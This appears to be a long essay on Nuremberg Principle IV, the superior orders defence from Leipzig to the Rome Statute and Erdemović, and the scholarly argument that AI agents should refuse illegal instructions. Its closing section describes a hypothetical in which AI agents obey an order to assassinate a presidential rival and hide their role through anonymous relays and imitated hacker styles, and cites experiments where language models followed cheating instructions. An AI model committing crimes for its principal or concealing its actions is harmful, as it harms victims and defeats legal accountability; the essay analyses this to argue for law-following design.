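# Nuremberg Principle IV and the argument that AI agents should refuse illegal orders

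## Nuremberg, 1945 to 1950: orders as an excuse, and the moral choice test

Under Nuremberg Principle IV, a rule of international criminal law, an order from a government or a superior does not excuse a person who commits an international crime, as long as that person could have made a moral choice. The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that codifies international law for the United Nations, drafted the rule in 1950 from the charter and judgment of the court that had tried the leading Nazis at Nuremberg. Some writers on artificial intelligence use the rule, and the soldier's duty to disobey that developed alongside it, to argue that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, not only by producing text) should refuse illegal instructions. Whether the rule supports that argument depends on its exact terms and on what the lawyers who drafted it assumed about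 the person who obeys.

Those lawyers faced an old difficulty. An army punishes soldiers for refusing orders, but a court may later punish them for carrying those orders out. A soldier on trial will naturally raise the superior orders defence, the plea that an accused is not guilty because a government or superior ordered the act. A court can instead treat the order only as mitigation, which means it convicts the accused but counts the order as a reason for a lighter sentence.

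### The plea before 1945

National laws differed on whether orders excused a crime. Article 47 of the German Military Penal Code of 1872 made the superior alone responsible for a crime committed on orders, unless the subordinate had gone beyond the order or had known that it aimed at a crime. The German Supreme Court at Leipzig applied a similar rule in 1921, when it tried two U-boat officers who had fired on the lifeboats of a sunken hospital ship, the Llandovery Castle. The judges accepted that the commander had ordered the shooting and that subordinates may normally assume an order is legal. They convicted the two men anyway, because killing defenceless people in lifeboats was "without any doubt whatever against the law" and the officers knew it.

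By contrast, paragraph 347 of the American army's Rules of Land Warfare exempted soldiers from punishment for war crimes that their government or commanders had ordered. It stayed in force until 1944. *German Precedent on Superior Order Doctrine*, part of the 1948 judgment by Military Tribunal II, an American court at Nuremberg, argues that the paragraph protected the ranks and never the commanders, but even on that reading an ordinary soldier had a complete defence.

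Robert Jackson, the chief American prosecutor, described the combined effect of such rules in his opening address of 21 November 1945, which the history website PHDN reproduces. Subordinates could plead their superiors' orders, and the superiors could plead that their deeds were acts of state, for which no individual had to answer. Jackson said the two doctrines together had given immunity to practically everyone involved in the greatest crimes. He thought the plea of superior orders had merit in some cases, though. Lance D. Jones quotes a June 1945 letter in which Jackson told President Truman that a conscript assigned to a firing squad should not have to answer for the validity of the sentence. Jackson thought the case was different when rank or the latitude of the orders gave a person discretion.

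### Article 8 and what the judges added to it

The Allies founded the International Military Tribunal, usually called the Nuremberg Tribunal, by a charter of August 1945. Article 8 of the Charter, in the copy held in the Legal Tools database, removed the superior orders defence by providing that the fact that a defendant acted on the order of his government or of a superior "shall not free him from responsibility". The order "may be considered in mitigation of punishment" if the Tribunal finds that justice requires it. Neither provision makes the outcome depend on whether the defendant could have refused.

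The judges introduced that question themselves. In the passage of the judgment on Article 8, which PHDN also reproduces, they said the article was in line with the law of all nations, and that no one had ever recognised an order to kill or torture in breach of the laws of war as a defence. That was too strong, given what the American manual had contained two years earlier. They then wrote that the existence of an order did not settle guilt and that the true test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible", a sentence that later lawyers have argued over.

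This is the moral choice test, and it fits poorly with Article 8, which it was supposed to explain. If guilt depends on whether the defendant had a choice, a defendant who had none should go free, but Article 8 seems to allow a lighter sentence at most.

The Tribunal had little need to resolve the matter, because the defendants who relied most on orders were very senior. Wilhelm Keitel had headed the high command of the German armed forces. According to the verdict, as TracesOfWar prints it, he did not deny his connection with the acts and relied on the defence that he was a soldier under orders. The judges replied that Article 8 prohibited that defence. They also refused to mitigate his sentence, because superior orders could not justify mitigation, even for a soldier, when the crimes were so shocking. They did not apply the moral choice test. Alfred Jodl, the high command's chief of operations,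 also pleaded orders. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 47th meeting* (1950) reports that Manley Hudson, the Commission's American member, reminded his colleagues that the Tribunal had found nothing in Jodl's plea to justify reducing his penalty.

### What counted as a moral choice

The test got its content from later trials that American judges held at Nuremberg under Control Council Law No. 10. This occupation law had the same rule on orders as Article 8. In April 1948 Military Tribunal II gave judgment on commanders of the Einsatzgruppen, the mobile SS units that had shot vast numbers of Jews and others behind the eastern front. Those who admitted the killings argued that they had been soldiers under orders and therefore had no will of their own.

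The reply in Military Tribunal II's *Superior Orders* is the passage of the Nuremberg record that bears most directly on machines, although the judges were writing about soldiers. They held that a soldier's obedience "is not the obedience of an automaton". The soldier is "a reasoning agent", who neither responds like a machine nor is expected to. If every order bound unconditionally, they argued, a corporal could kill the lieutenant on a sergeant's orders, the sergeant could kill the captain on the lieutenant's orders, and so on up the ranks, and none of the killers would be to blame. The judges held that a subordinate must obey only lawful orders that concern military duty and lie within the superior's authority.

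A soldier might know that an order was criminal but obey it because he feared the consequences of refusing. The judges considered this under duress, a separate defence that the accused acted under a threat. For the defence to succeed, the harm done by obeying must not be disproportionately greater than the harm that would have followed from disobeying. In their example, a subordinate kills a person he knows to be innocent, when refusing would have meant a few days of confinement. The plea fails because the killing is a far greater harm than the confinement. The subordinate faced a real penalty, but he still had a moral choice because he could be expected to bear it.

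No court would punish a man who pulls a lethal lever with a loaded pistol at his head, according to Military Tribunal II's *Duress Needed for Plea of Superior Orders*, since no law requires an innocent man to give up his life to avoid committing a crime he condemns. The threat can be slightly less immediate than the pistol, but it has to be "imminent, real and inevitable". The remark about giving up one's life can conflict with the comparison of harms. A soldier who kills a hundred people to save himself does far more harm than he avoids, so he should be guilty on the comparison of harms, but perhaps not on the remark about giving up one's life. The judges did not have to resolve this conflict, because they found no sign that any defendant had killed under such a threat.

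The judges looked at what had happened to people who refused. Otto Ohlendorf, one of the commanders on trial, testified that he had kept men who disagreed with the order away from the executions and had sent some of them back to Germany. Another witness said the same of a second commander, but conceded that practice may have differed between units. The judges also looked at how the defendants had behaved elsewhere. In Norway, Werner Braune had cancelled orders and released hostages, in open conflict with the Reich commissioner there, and no one disciplined him for it. Asked whether he had ever spared any Jewish victim in the east, he answered that he had seen no possibility of exceptions. Willy Seibert's own lawyer hoped to show how helpless a German soldier was when given an order. When Seibert was asked whether he would shoot his parents if ordered to, he requested a night to consider.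 The next morning he said he would not, and that he would not shoot a Jewish couple in front of their children either.

To plead duress, the subordinate also had to oppose the order constantly; a moment's inward revolt when it arrived was not enough. If he agreed with the order, so that his will merged with his superior's, he could not plead duress. The court therefore had to find out both what would have happened if he had refused and what he himself wanted. The second inquiry makes sense only for someone whose will could differ from that of the person giving the order.

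In the trial of the directors of the chemical combine I.G. Farben, another American tribunal read the same sentence much more broadly. The accused had used forced labour and pleaded necessity, meaning that circumstances left them no acceptable alternative to breaking the law. The text in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal Volume VIII* repeats that an order is no justification in itself, but says it becomes "a complete defense" where circumstances leave the person who receives it no moral choice other than to comply. The judges interpreted "moral choice" by looking at the general conditions of life in Nazi Germany. They relied on the earlier trial of the steel magnate Friedrich Flick and five associates, in which four of the accused had benefited from the necessity plea. These were businessmen working under state labour regulations, who faced much less direct coercion than a man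 with a pistol at his head.

### The Commission's argument in June 1950

The UN General Assembly affirmed the principles of the Charter and the judgment in December 1946, and a year later it directed the International Law Commission to formulate them. According to the Commission's *Formulation of the Nürnberg Principles*, its members concluded in 1949 that their task was only to put the principles into words, not to judge whether they were sound international law. The draft of Principle IV by their special rapporteur, the Greek jurist Jean Spiropoulos, repeated both halves of Article 8 and left moral choice to his commentary.

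On 14 June 1950, Jesús María Yepes of Colombia said he would have to vote against the draft, according to the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 46th meeting* (1950). He argued that free will was an essential principle of law and that a soldier who must obey or risk his life faces an overpowering force. The chairman, Georges Scelle of France, partly agreed. A French military tribunal was then handling the case of soldiers accused of the massacre at Oradour, where German troops had shut old men, women and children in a church and set fire to it. Some criminal lawyers held that the accused had faced a choice between obeying and being killed, and others disagreed. Scelle wanted the text to permit acquittal as well as a lighter sentence.

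Roberto Córdova of Mexico rejected this. He compared the officer who orders torture to a gangster who forces one of his men to commit a crime. In both cases, he argued, the subordinate acts under constraint but remains responsible, because a man must act rightly even if it means his death. That standard is harsher than anything in the Einsatzgruppen judgment. The next day, Ricardo Alfaro of Panama argued that every act in a totalitarian state follows from an order, so the plea would excuse everyone except the dictator. He added that people could choose even there, and gave the example of Field Marshal Rommel burning Hitler's order to massacre captured commandos.

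James Brierly of Britain proposed the solution, which was to add the judges' own words to the rule: "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". Córdova saw at once that this implied a complete defence for anyone who lacked the choice. J. P. A. François of the Netherlands accused Brierly of camouflaging the decision with a formula that did not settle it, and Shuhsi Hsu of China thought the change would weaken the principle. Spiropoulos made the most careful objection. He had once read the judges' sentence about moral choice as Brierly did, but the Tribunal had stated flatly in two other passages of the judgment that Article 8 barred the defence, and he now believed that moral choice affected only the degree of responsibility. He had argued in a separate report for abandoning the strict rule, but he thought the Commission's job was to report what the Tribunal had decided.

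Hudson answered that the passage made sense only if it concerned a defence, and not merely the size of the penalty. Faris el-Khoury of Syria went further and argued that guilt depended on the liberty to choose and had nothing to do with orders. Spiropoulos's reading probably fits the text of the judgment better, since the judges applied Article 8 to Keitel as a flat prohibition. But his reading gives "the true test" very little effect, and the Commission preferred Brierly's, adopting the amendment by nine votes to three.

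On the same day the members also voted to keep the sentence on mitigation, by ten votes to none with two abstentions, but it is missing from the final text. The International Law Commission's *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950) explains the omission by referring back to Principle III, on heads of state and senior officials. The Commission had removed the Charter's words on mitigation from that principle because mitigation is for the court trying the case to decide. Article 7 of the Charter had forbidden mitigation for officials, while Article 8 had permitted it for subordinates. Removing both provisions leaves sentencing to the judge, so Principle IV does not abolish mitigation by omitting it.

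The final principle provides that acting on the order of a government or a superior does not free a person "from responsibility under international law" if a moral choice was in fact possible, a condition Brierly had supplied. This wording removes an excuse after the event, but it does not explicitly command anyone to refuse an order.

### Standing of the text, and two ways to read the proviso

Principle IV is not a treaty provision. The Commission sent its formulation to the General Assembly without recommending any further step. In December 1950 the Assembly forwarded it to governments for comment and asked the Commission to take their observations into account in a planned code of offences. The Assembly had endorsed the principles of the Charter and the judgment in 1946, before anyone had drafted the moral choice proviso. The principle's authority therefore comes from the Charter, the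 judgment and later law, which has separate rules for duress and for manifestly unlawful orders (orders whose illegality would be obvious to an ordinary person in the subordinate's place).

On a narrow reading, the proviso covers only duress, so a person lacks a moral choice only when a grave threat backs the order. The Einsatzgruppen judgment supports this reading, since the judges quoted the test while discussing duress. Brierly took a still stricter view, telling the Commission that superior orders were no defence where the accused had "any option". But the narrow reading makes the proviso nearly redundant, because *Law Reports Vol 15*, the United Nations War Crimes Commission's survey of the trials, already listed superior orders and duress as separate pleas.

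On a wider reading, circumstances other than a threat can also remove the choice. The I.G. Farben judges took this view, or something close to it, and Brierly did too in an unguarded remark. When the discussion on 15 June moved on to the crime of waging aggressive war, he said that "a private soldier had no moral choice", and he meant every private, whether or not anyone had threatened him. The wider reading fits this remark, since a private has no say in whether his country goes to war, and it also fits Jackson's conscript on the firing squad. The danger, as Alfaro described, is that nearly everyone in a thorough dictatorship can claim to have had no say.

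The lawyers were arguing about a human being whose freedom had been restricted. On 13 June Scelle had roughly defined the individual in international law as a person "possessing free will and capable of committing acts". The Commission's commentary on Principle I repeats the Tribunal's statement that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities". Nobody in 1950 had reason to consider a subordinate that could carry out an order but might never have had a will that the order could override.

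## Eichmann and the Rome Statute: when an order is plainly unlawful

Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter treated orders that any soldier could see were criminal the same as orders that only a lawyer would recognise as criminal. Later courts and treaty-makers made that distinction central to the law. The best-known statement of the distinction comes from Israel, where courts used it in the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who ran the section for Jewish affairs in the Reich's security headquarters and organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps.

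### Eichmann's plea and the black flag

According to the District Court of Jerusalem's *Eichmann Judgement* (1961), Eichmann's main defence was that he had done everything on orders from his superiors. He said the SS had trained him in blind obedience and no one had released him from his oath of loyalty. After the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where senior officials coordinated the extermination of Europe's Jews, he felt like Pontius Pilate, because "the popes of the empire" had laid down the line and he had only to obey. His obedience apparently had a limit, though. Under cross-examination, he said he believed he would have shot himself if his superiors had ordered him to deal with the extermination itself.

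Under Israeli law, this plea could not lead to an acquittal. The ordinary criminal code excused a person for obeying an order he was legally bound to obey, unless the order was manifestly unlawful. Section 8 of a special 1950 law removed that defence for Nazi crimes, along with the defences of constraint and necessity. Section 11 let the court count the same circumstances in mitigation, but only if the offender had done his best to reduce the gravity of the consequences. It also set a minimum of ten years in prison for the worst offences. The judges compared this scheme with Article 8.

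Because of the mitigation clause, the judges still had to ask whether Eichmann's orders were manifestly unlawful. They took their definition from an Israeli military court that had tried border policemen for shooting nearly fifty Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim in October 1956. The villagers had come home from work after a curfew they had not heard about began. Benjamin Halevi, who presided over that court, was also one of Eichmann's three judges. The Kafr Qasim court said that the illegality of such an order flies over it "like a black flag", as a warning. The illegality must appear on the face of the order and be "repulsive to the heart" to anyone whose eye is not blind and whose heart is not stony and corrupt. Illegality that only legal experts can detect is not enough. On appeal, a higher military court added that the rule relies on a feeling of legality deep in every human conscience, even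 in people who know nothing of law books.

The test is objective. Judges decide as a question of law whether the order was manifestly unlawful, and an accused's failure to notice that it was is no defence. But holding an untrained soldier to this test is fair only on the assumption that almost all people would recoil from such an order without having to look up the law.

The Supreme Court's *Eichmann Appeals Judgement* (1962) explains why the law holds soldiers responsible only for obeying plainly unlawful orders. Soldiers risk punishment whether they refuse or obey. They often cannot tell on the spot whether an order is lawful, and an army cannot have them ponder every command. They can, however, follow a rule that covers only the obvious cases.

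The District Court that tried Eichmann found that the extermination order was manifestly unlawful, and so were the lesser orders to persecute Jews, even those issued as legislation. Eichmann told Judge Halevi he had realised at the time that "this solution by the use of force was something illegal, something terrible".

### Beyond his orders

The judges then considered why Eichmann had obeyed. His reasons could not affect the conviction, but they did affect the judges' assessment of his moral responsibility. He might have obeyed against his conscience because he saw no escape, "with inner indifference like an obedient automaton", or because he agreed with the orders. They concluded that he had agreed. His superiors decided matters of principle, but working out the details took constant initiative. Von Thadden, a Foreign Ministry official, testified that Eichmann invariably refused requests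 for exceptions and had called von Thadden's approach weak-kneed. When Hitler ordered the execution of captured Allied airmen near the end of the war, and a German general tried to get around the order, Eichmann insisted that the Jews among them had to die.

The Supreme Court's most telling evidence came from Hungary. In July 1944 Hitler agreed that some Hungarian Jews could emigrate to Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. Eichmann set out to prevent this. He planned to deport them before officials had completed the formalities, and he considered stopping any transports that did leave as they crossed France. The judges argued that if he had only wanted to obey, he could have relied on Hitler's consent and let tens of thousands of people go, and nobody would have reprimanded him.

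The Supreme Court judges concluded that Eichmann had received no orders, which goes too far. The same judgment attributes the idea of the extermination to Hitler. The German envoy in Budapest also reported in a telegram that Eichmann had cited the opposition of Himmler, the head of the SS, and proposed to ask Hitler for a new decision if necessary. He was looking for authority for what he already wanted to do. The District Court's description of a man who went to every extreme within his orders fits the evidence better.

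Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher who covered the trial for the *New Yorker*, described Eichmann in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) as a careerist rather than a fanatic, a man who had never thought about what he was doing. She still agreed that he should hang. The historians David Cesarani and Bettina Stangneth have since argued that he was a committed antisemite. Stangneth, who worked from interviews he gave in Argentina before his capture, concluded that he had pretended at his trial to be a minor official. The plea of superior orders fails on either account, because thoughtlessness does not excuse a failure to recognize that an order is plainly unlawful.

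### The three conditions of Article 33

The black flag test was national law, while international tribunals kept Article 8's flat bar on the defence of superior orders. Charles Garraway, who served on the British delegation that helped negotiate the Rome Statute, traces the bar's strictness to the drafting of the Charter in *Superior Orders and the International Criminal Court* (Articles of War, 2024). The Soviet delegate, Iona Nikitchenko, asked whether it was proper to speak of major criminals as carrying out a superior's order at all, and the drafters wrote Article 8 with such men in mind. States tried and failed to agree on a general rule in 1949 and again in 1977. In the 1990s, the statutes of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda repeated Article 8's formula, although those courts could also try people of low rank.

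The *Rome Statute*, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), departs from that formula. Under Article 33, an order does not relieve the accused of responsibility unless they were legally obliged to obey the government or superior in question, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The article's second paragraph classes every order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, which in practice limits the defence to war crimes.

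Suppose a lieutenant orders a private to shoot disarmed prisoners. The private has a general duty to obey the lieutenant, and after months of propaganda he may sincerely believe that these prisoners have no rights. The first two conditions could therefore be met, but the third is not, because the order is criminal on its face. The private is guilty and can at most hope for a lighter sentence. If the shooting is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, the third condition fails under the second paragraph, regardless of how the order looked.

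Now suppose the lieutenant orders a gunner to shell a building he knows is a school full of refugees, but tells her it is a barracks. Armies may lawfully shell barracks, the gunner cannot see the target, and nothing in the order shows that he is lying. All three conditions hold, so she has the defence. If she recognises the school on her map before firing, the order still looks ordinary, but she now knows it is unlawful. The second condition fails, so she loses the defence.

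The lieutenant's order misleads the gunner more than it pressures her. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, distinguishes orders that work by telling subordinates what is right or what the situation is from those that pressure them through drilled reflexes or threats. He argues that either kind can excuse the subordinate but can never justify the act. The shelling of the school therefore remains a crime, and the lieutenant is responsible for it even if the gunner is excused.

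She may not need Article 33, because Article 32 covers mistakes of fact, and someone who honestly believes she is shelling a barracks does not intend to attack civilians. Article 33 matters more when a subordinate knows the facts but gets the law wrong. Garraway quotes the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who observed in 1952 that the rules of warfare are often controversial and that soldiers may commit what would otherwise be a war crime on an order meant as a reprisal. Lauterpacht did not think a soldier under war discipline could scrupulously weigh an order's legal merits.

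Paola Gaeta, an Italian international lawyer, made the best-known criticism of Article 33 in 1999. She argued that customary international law had already excluded the defence for all international crimes, so the article was a step backwards. She also argued that treating war crimes differently was illogical, because the Statute lists them so specifically that an order to commit one would always be manifestly unlawful.

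Garraway replies that there was no settled rule to undermine, since lawyers had disagreed about the defence for almost a century. The new court could also try junior soldiers for single war crimes, and a rule made for the Nazi leadership could be unjust to them. He adds that the test is so strict that the cases decided under the Nuremberg formula would probably all have had the same outcome under it. This last point reassures critics but weakens his own case somewhat, because it suggests that the exception will seldom matter. But Gaeta's second argument underrates cases like Lauterpacht's, in which the written law clearly makes an act a crime but this is unclear to the soldier carrying it out.

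The ICC first ruled on the article in June 2024, when its judges convicted Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz, by a majority, of some of the war crimes and crimes against humanity he was charged with. According to the ICC's *Questions and answers* (2024), the charges concerned Timbuktu in 2012 and 2013, when the armed groups Ansar Dine and Al-Qaida in the Islamic Maghreb controlled the city. Fin-Jasper Langmack notes in *Superior Orders: A (Hopefully) Overlooked Afterthought* (2025) that the judgment reaches superior orders only on page 815 of 822. The judges said the defence had not substantiated the plea, which was enough to dismiss it, but they interpreted the article anyway.

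By considering the plea at all, they implied that orders from an armed group, and not only from a state, can create the necessary obligation to obey. Langmack approves, because a fighter in such a group also faces punishment for disobedience. He objects to two other holdings. The first denies the defence to people who assist a crime rather than commit it themselves, a limit for which he finds no support in the drafting records. On this reading, the gunner could plead Article 33, but a driver accused of assisting her by bringing the shells could not, although he knew even less about the target. The second holding makes an order to commit a war crime manifestly unlawful whenever the same conduct is also a crime against humanity. Langmack replies that the second paragraph of Article 33 was a diplomatic concession and does not describe how orders look to soldiers. Some crimes against humanity,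 such as severe unlawful deprivation of liberty, take careful legal assessment to recognise. Since the plea had no factual basis in the case, a later chamber could fairly easily take a different view.

### Duress: the case of Erdemović

A soldier who knows that an order is criminal cannot use Article 33, but he may still plead duress. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in shooting hundreds of Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica at a farm in July 1995. He told the Yugoslavia tribunal that he refused at first and was told he could line up with the victims. By his own estimate, he killed about seventy people. Garraway points out that the order was manifestly illegal and Erdemović knew it, so Article 33 would not have helped him.

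In 1997 the tribunal's appeal judges held, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. The majority thus rejected the exception that the Einsatzgruppen judges had made for a man with a pistol at his head. Antonio Cassese dissented, stressing that the prisoners would probably have died whatever Erdemović did, in which case refusing would only have added his own death to theirs. Erdemović eventually received a five-year sentence.

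The Rome Statute is more lenient on this point. *The Defences of Duress and Mistake of Law* (Armed Groups and International Law, 2025) sets out the conditions in Article 31. The accused must face an imminent threat of death or serious bodily harm, to himself or someone else, and must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid it. He must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he seeks to avoid, and he loses the defence if he voluntarily brought about the threat. The article does not exclude killing, so a future defendant in Erdemović's position could at least argue duress. His case would depend on what would have happened to him if he had refused, whereas the gunner's depends on what she knew and whether anyone could have seen that the order was unlawful.

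### From a lost excuse to a duty to refuse

All these rules govern how a court treats someone who has already obeyed. A duty to refuse the order in the first place goes further, and some courts have explicitly recognized one. The Leipzig judges wrote in 1921 that the U-boat officers in the Llandovery Castle case "should, therefore, have refused to obey". Takemura (2015), in *The History of the Defence of Superior Orders*, cites the Yugoslavia tribunal's first sentencing judgment in Erdemović's case, where the tribunal asserted a duty to disobey manifestly illegal orders.

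Colangelo (2018), in *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, derives the duty to disobey from the loss of obedience to orders as an excuse. If an order no longer protects the person who obeys it, then obeying breaks the law, and the subordinate must refuse. The argument is sound for soldiers, because criminal law already forbids them to murder prisoners, and that prohibition applies once the order cannot excuse the killing. But the duty comes from the prohibition, so losing the excuse would create no duty for a subordinate to whom the prohibition never applied.

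In American law the threshold for that duty owes much to the court martial of Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley said his captain had ordered the killings. The military judge instructed the jury that an order was no excuse if Calley knew it was unlawful, or if a man of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. His lawyers argued on appeal that this test was unfair to the least intelligent soldiers. The Court of Military Appeals replied in 1973 that even the most ignorant man in the army had to know that he could not kill infants and unarmed villagers who offered no resistance. *How a Nazi trial ended the just-following-orders defense for US troops* (Sisk, 2025) uses the same standard when it summarises American policy as a duty to disobey.

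The 2016 edition of the Defense Department's law of war manual, which Colangelo cites, lists firing on the shipwrecked and killing defenceless people who have submitted to American forces as examples of "clearly illegal orders". Colangelo agrees that an order is not manifestly illegal if its illegality is debatable or depends on judging the situation. That standard is hard to reconcile with his own thesis that an order to use a nuclear weapon near civilians may be manifestly illegal if conventional weapons could achieve a similar military objective. An officer could hardly know whether they could without judging the situation.

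The duty became a political dispute on 18 November 2025, when six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or the intelligence services, told troops in a video that they could and must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this seditious behaviour, punishable by death. The Defense Department opened an investigation of one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain. Later that month the *Washington Post* reported that American forces had struck a suspected drug boat in the Caribbean a second time and killed survivors of the first strike, a case close to the manual's example of the shipwrecked. Officials defended the second strike as lawful. The six had restated a rule already in the manual, but they had not named any particular order, and the difficulty for a soldier is usually knowing whether a particular order is illegal.

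American courts make that difficulty worse by presuming that orders are lawful. Michael New, an army medic, refused in 1995 to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he thought the order illegal. A court-martial convicted him, and the higher courts let the conviction stand. A soldier who refuses an order of doubtful legality therefore risks conviction if the courts find the order lawful.

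In *Living Up to Rules* (2007), the Harvard law professor Martha Minow doubts that rules about the superior orders defence change much of what soldiers do. She opens with a case in which the threat of punishment apparently worked. In 1945 the Swedish diplomat Raoul Wallenberg warned an SS general that he would see him hanged if the general carried out Eichmann's order to massacre the Jews of the Budapest ghetto, and more than 60,000 people survived. But Wallenberg was threatening one senior officer personally, near the end of a war that Germany was losing. Ordinary soldiers face only a general rule, while months of training in obedience and pressure from their unit push them to follow orders. Minow surveys psychological research on obedience and conformity and concludes that individual liability is unlikely to change conduct. She also thinks that serious abuses now come less from explicit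 orders than from lax supervision, tacit encouragement and stress, which a rule about refusing orders does not address. She would still restrict the defence, as a symbol of individual responsibility. To prevent abuses, she favours better training, commanders who visibly care about the law, and legal advice as part of every unit's daily work.

In *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026), Ellen Nohle, a legal adviser at the IHL Centre, draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar research. She argues that because people tend to obey even without a legal duty to, the law can safely make refusal easier. She objects that American soldiers may test an order against the rules that protect human dignity, but not against the ban on aggressive war or the constitutional limits on the president's power to start one. She asks whether the law could oblige American troops to invade Greenland. She proposes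 a right to refuse any order that the soldier honestly and reasonably believes to exceed those limits, with courts deciding disputes. This would go well beyond the black flag test, because few soldiers can tell from an order to board an aircraft whether the war they are being sent to fight is lawful.

Nohle supports her case with an objection to autonomous weapons. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, worried that robots lack the ability to tell legal orders from illegal ones. Nohle infers that people value this ability in human soldiers, and argues that the law should let soldiers use it.

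## The argument that AI agents should refuse illegal orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), imagine an American president, Palmer, who is losing her 2032 re-election campaign to Senator Stephens. Polls suggest that she would do better against his running mate. Through one of her AI military advisers, she secretly orders Cyber SEAL Team Six, a group of AI agents that specialises in dangerous computer operations, to assassinate Stephens. The agents study his travel plans, hack the controls of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge in Michigan, killing everyone on board. To hide their role, they route their messages through anonymous relays and imitate the coding style of well-known foreign hacking groups.

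The scenario adapts one that Justice Sonia Sotomayor raised in 2024, when the Supreme Court held that presidents are immune from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional authority. In her dissent, she feared that the ruling would protect a president who ordered the navy's SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. Legal scholars dispute that reading. But even if the president were immune, the order would be unlawful, because the killing would be murder and would violate the laws of war. Human soldiers would therefore have a duty to refuse it, but current law places no such duty on an AI agent.

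### Why fear of punishment matters

The argument starts from the fact that states can act only through agents. A head of state who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police officers and officials, and any of them may refuse, partly because they may be prosecuted for what they do. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates "a very powerful check" on the executive branch. Although O'Keefe and colleagues do not put it in those terms, this check depends on limits to the superior orders defence, since the threat works only if following orders is no excuse.

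An AI agent cannot be sent to prison for breaking the law. If its developers train it only to be loyal to its principal, the person or body whose instructions it takes, it becomes what O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman. A henchman obeys the law when a violation could get its principal into trouble, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, and breaks it when it expects the principal to gain. In some ways it would serve a criminal better than a human accomplice. It would not testify against its principal in exchange for a lighter sentence, its owner could erase its memory, and it might conceal its crimes even from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. Better control of AI would not solve the problem, because an agent that does exactly what its principal wants would commit a crime if the principal wanted one.

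If the president is immune and no court can punish the AI agents, nobody can be held legally responsible for the senator's death. Robert Jackson described much the same problem at Nuremberg.

O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that refusal must be part of the agent's design. A law-following AI would serve its principal loyally within the law, but would refuse illegal orders and refuse to pursue lawful goals by illegal means. They give priority to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law (the law of civil wrongs) rather than demanding obedience to every law, and they would let an agent run some legal risk. They consider the case strongest where AI agents exercise government power. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) concentrates on that case and leaves open whether private users should be free to employ agents that would break the law for them.

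The step about fear is the weakest. Martha Minow's survey of research on obedience suggested that individual liability does little to change what soldiers do, and a president could promise to pardon anyone who committed a federal crime for her. The argument probably still holds, because a coup needs many people to cooperate, so even a modest rate of refusal may stop one, and people refuse out of conscience as well as fear. An AI henchman has neither motive, and a government could run thousands of copies of it, all of which would presumably respond to the order in the same way.

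Some experimental evidence suggests that machines are more obedient agents than people. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, 2025) reports thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the most relevant ones, people wrote instructions for an agent, either another person or a large language model, that would report die rolls on their behalf, with higher reports earning more money, or declare income in a game about tax evasion. Human agents followed instructions to cheat fully in roughly 25 to 40 per cent of cases, and the models in roughly 60 to 95 per cent. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat at the task lowered the rate, but usually not to zero.

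A model that inflates a die roll may well refuse to plan an assassination, because developers train much harder against assisting with killings. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also long out of date. The experiments do support the narrower claim that many people balk at a plainly dishonest instruction without special preparation, while developers cannot count on a model to do the same unless they train it to.

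### The precedents behind the argument

The argument closely resembles the rule on superior orders, but O'Keefe and colleagues cite neither Nuremberg nor the Rome Statute. They rely mainly on the ordinary law of agency, which governs employees, brokers and others who act for someone else. Under that law, an agent has to obey instructions only if they are lawful, and remains personally liable for unlawful acts that the principal ordered. O'Keefe and colleagues mention soldiers briefly, as one example of how a government restrains itself through the duties of its staff. For soldiers' duty to disobey, they cite the Defense Department's law of war manual and a commentary on Sotomayor's scenario. They add that civil servants have a right to refuse unlawful orders, though its extent is unclear.

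Agency law suits O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's purpose better than Principle IV in one respect, because it covers every kind of unlawful instruction, while Principle IV concerns only international crimes. In another of their examples, a president tells AI agents at the tax authority to audit her political opponents. She would break American constitutional law but would not commit a crime that the Nuremberg judges would have recognised.

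In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues ask whether an AI system can be a good subordinate. They observe that people often expect human subordinates to question or override illegal orders, such as commands to harm innocent civilians. They cite the International Law Commission's 1950 principles, the Rome Statute and a 1956 American army manual. The first two support the claim only indirectly, since they only limit the excuse of having followed orders. Earp and colleagues do not think that the rule binds machines, and they accept the common view that AI systems are not moral agents and cannot be morally accountable. They use the precedent as a model of how a good subordinate behaves, and argue that designers morally ought to build limits on obedience into AI systems. One of their examples is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's 2009 proposal for "ethical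 regulators" that would stop autonomous weapons from attacking illegitimate targets.

AI companies have already written rules of this kind, and O'Keefe and colleagues quote two early ones. In 2023 Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude, a list of principles it used in training. One principle favoured the response least associated with illegal activity. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI required them to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions themselves.

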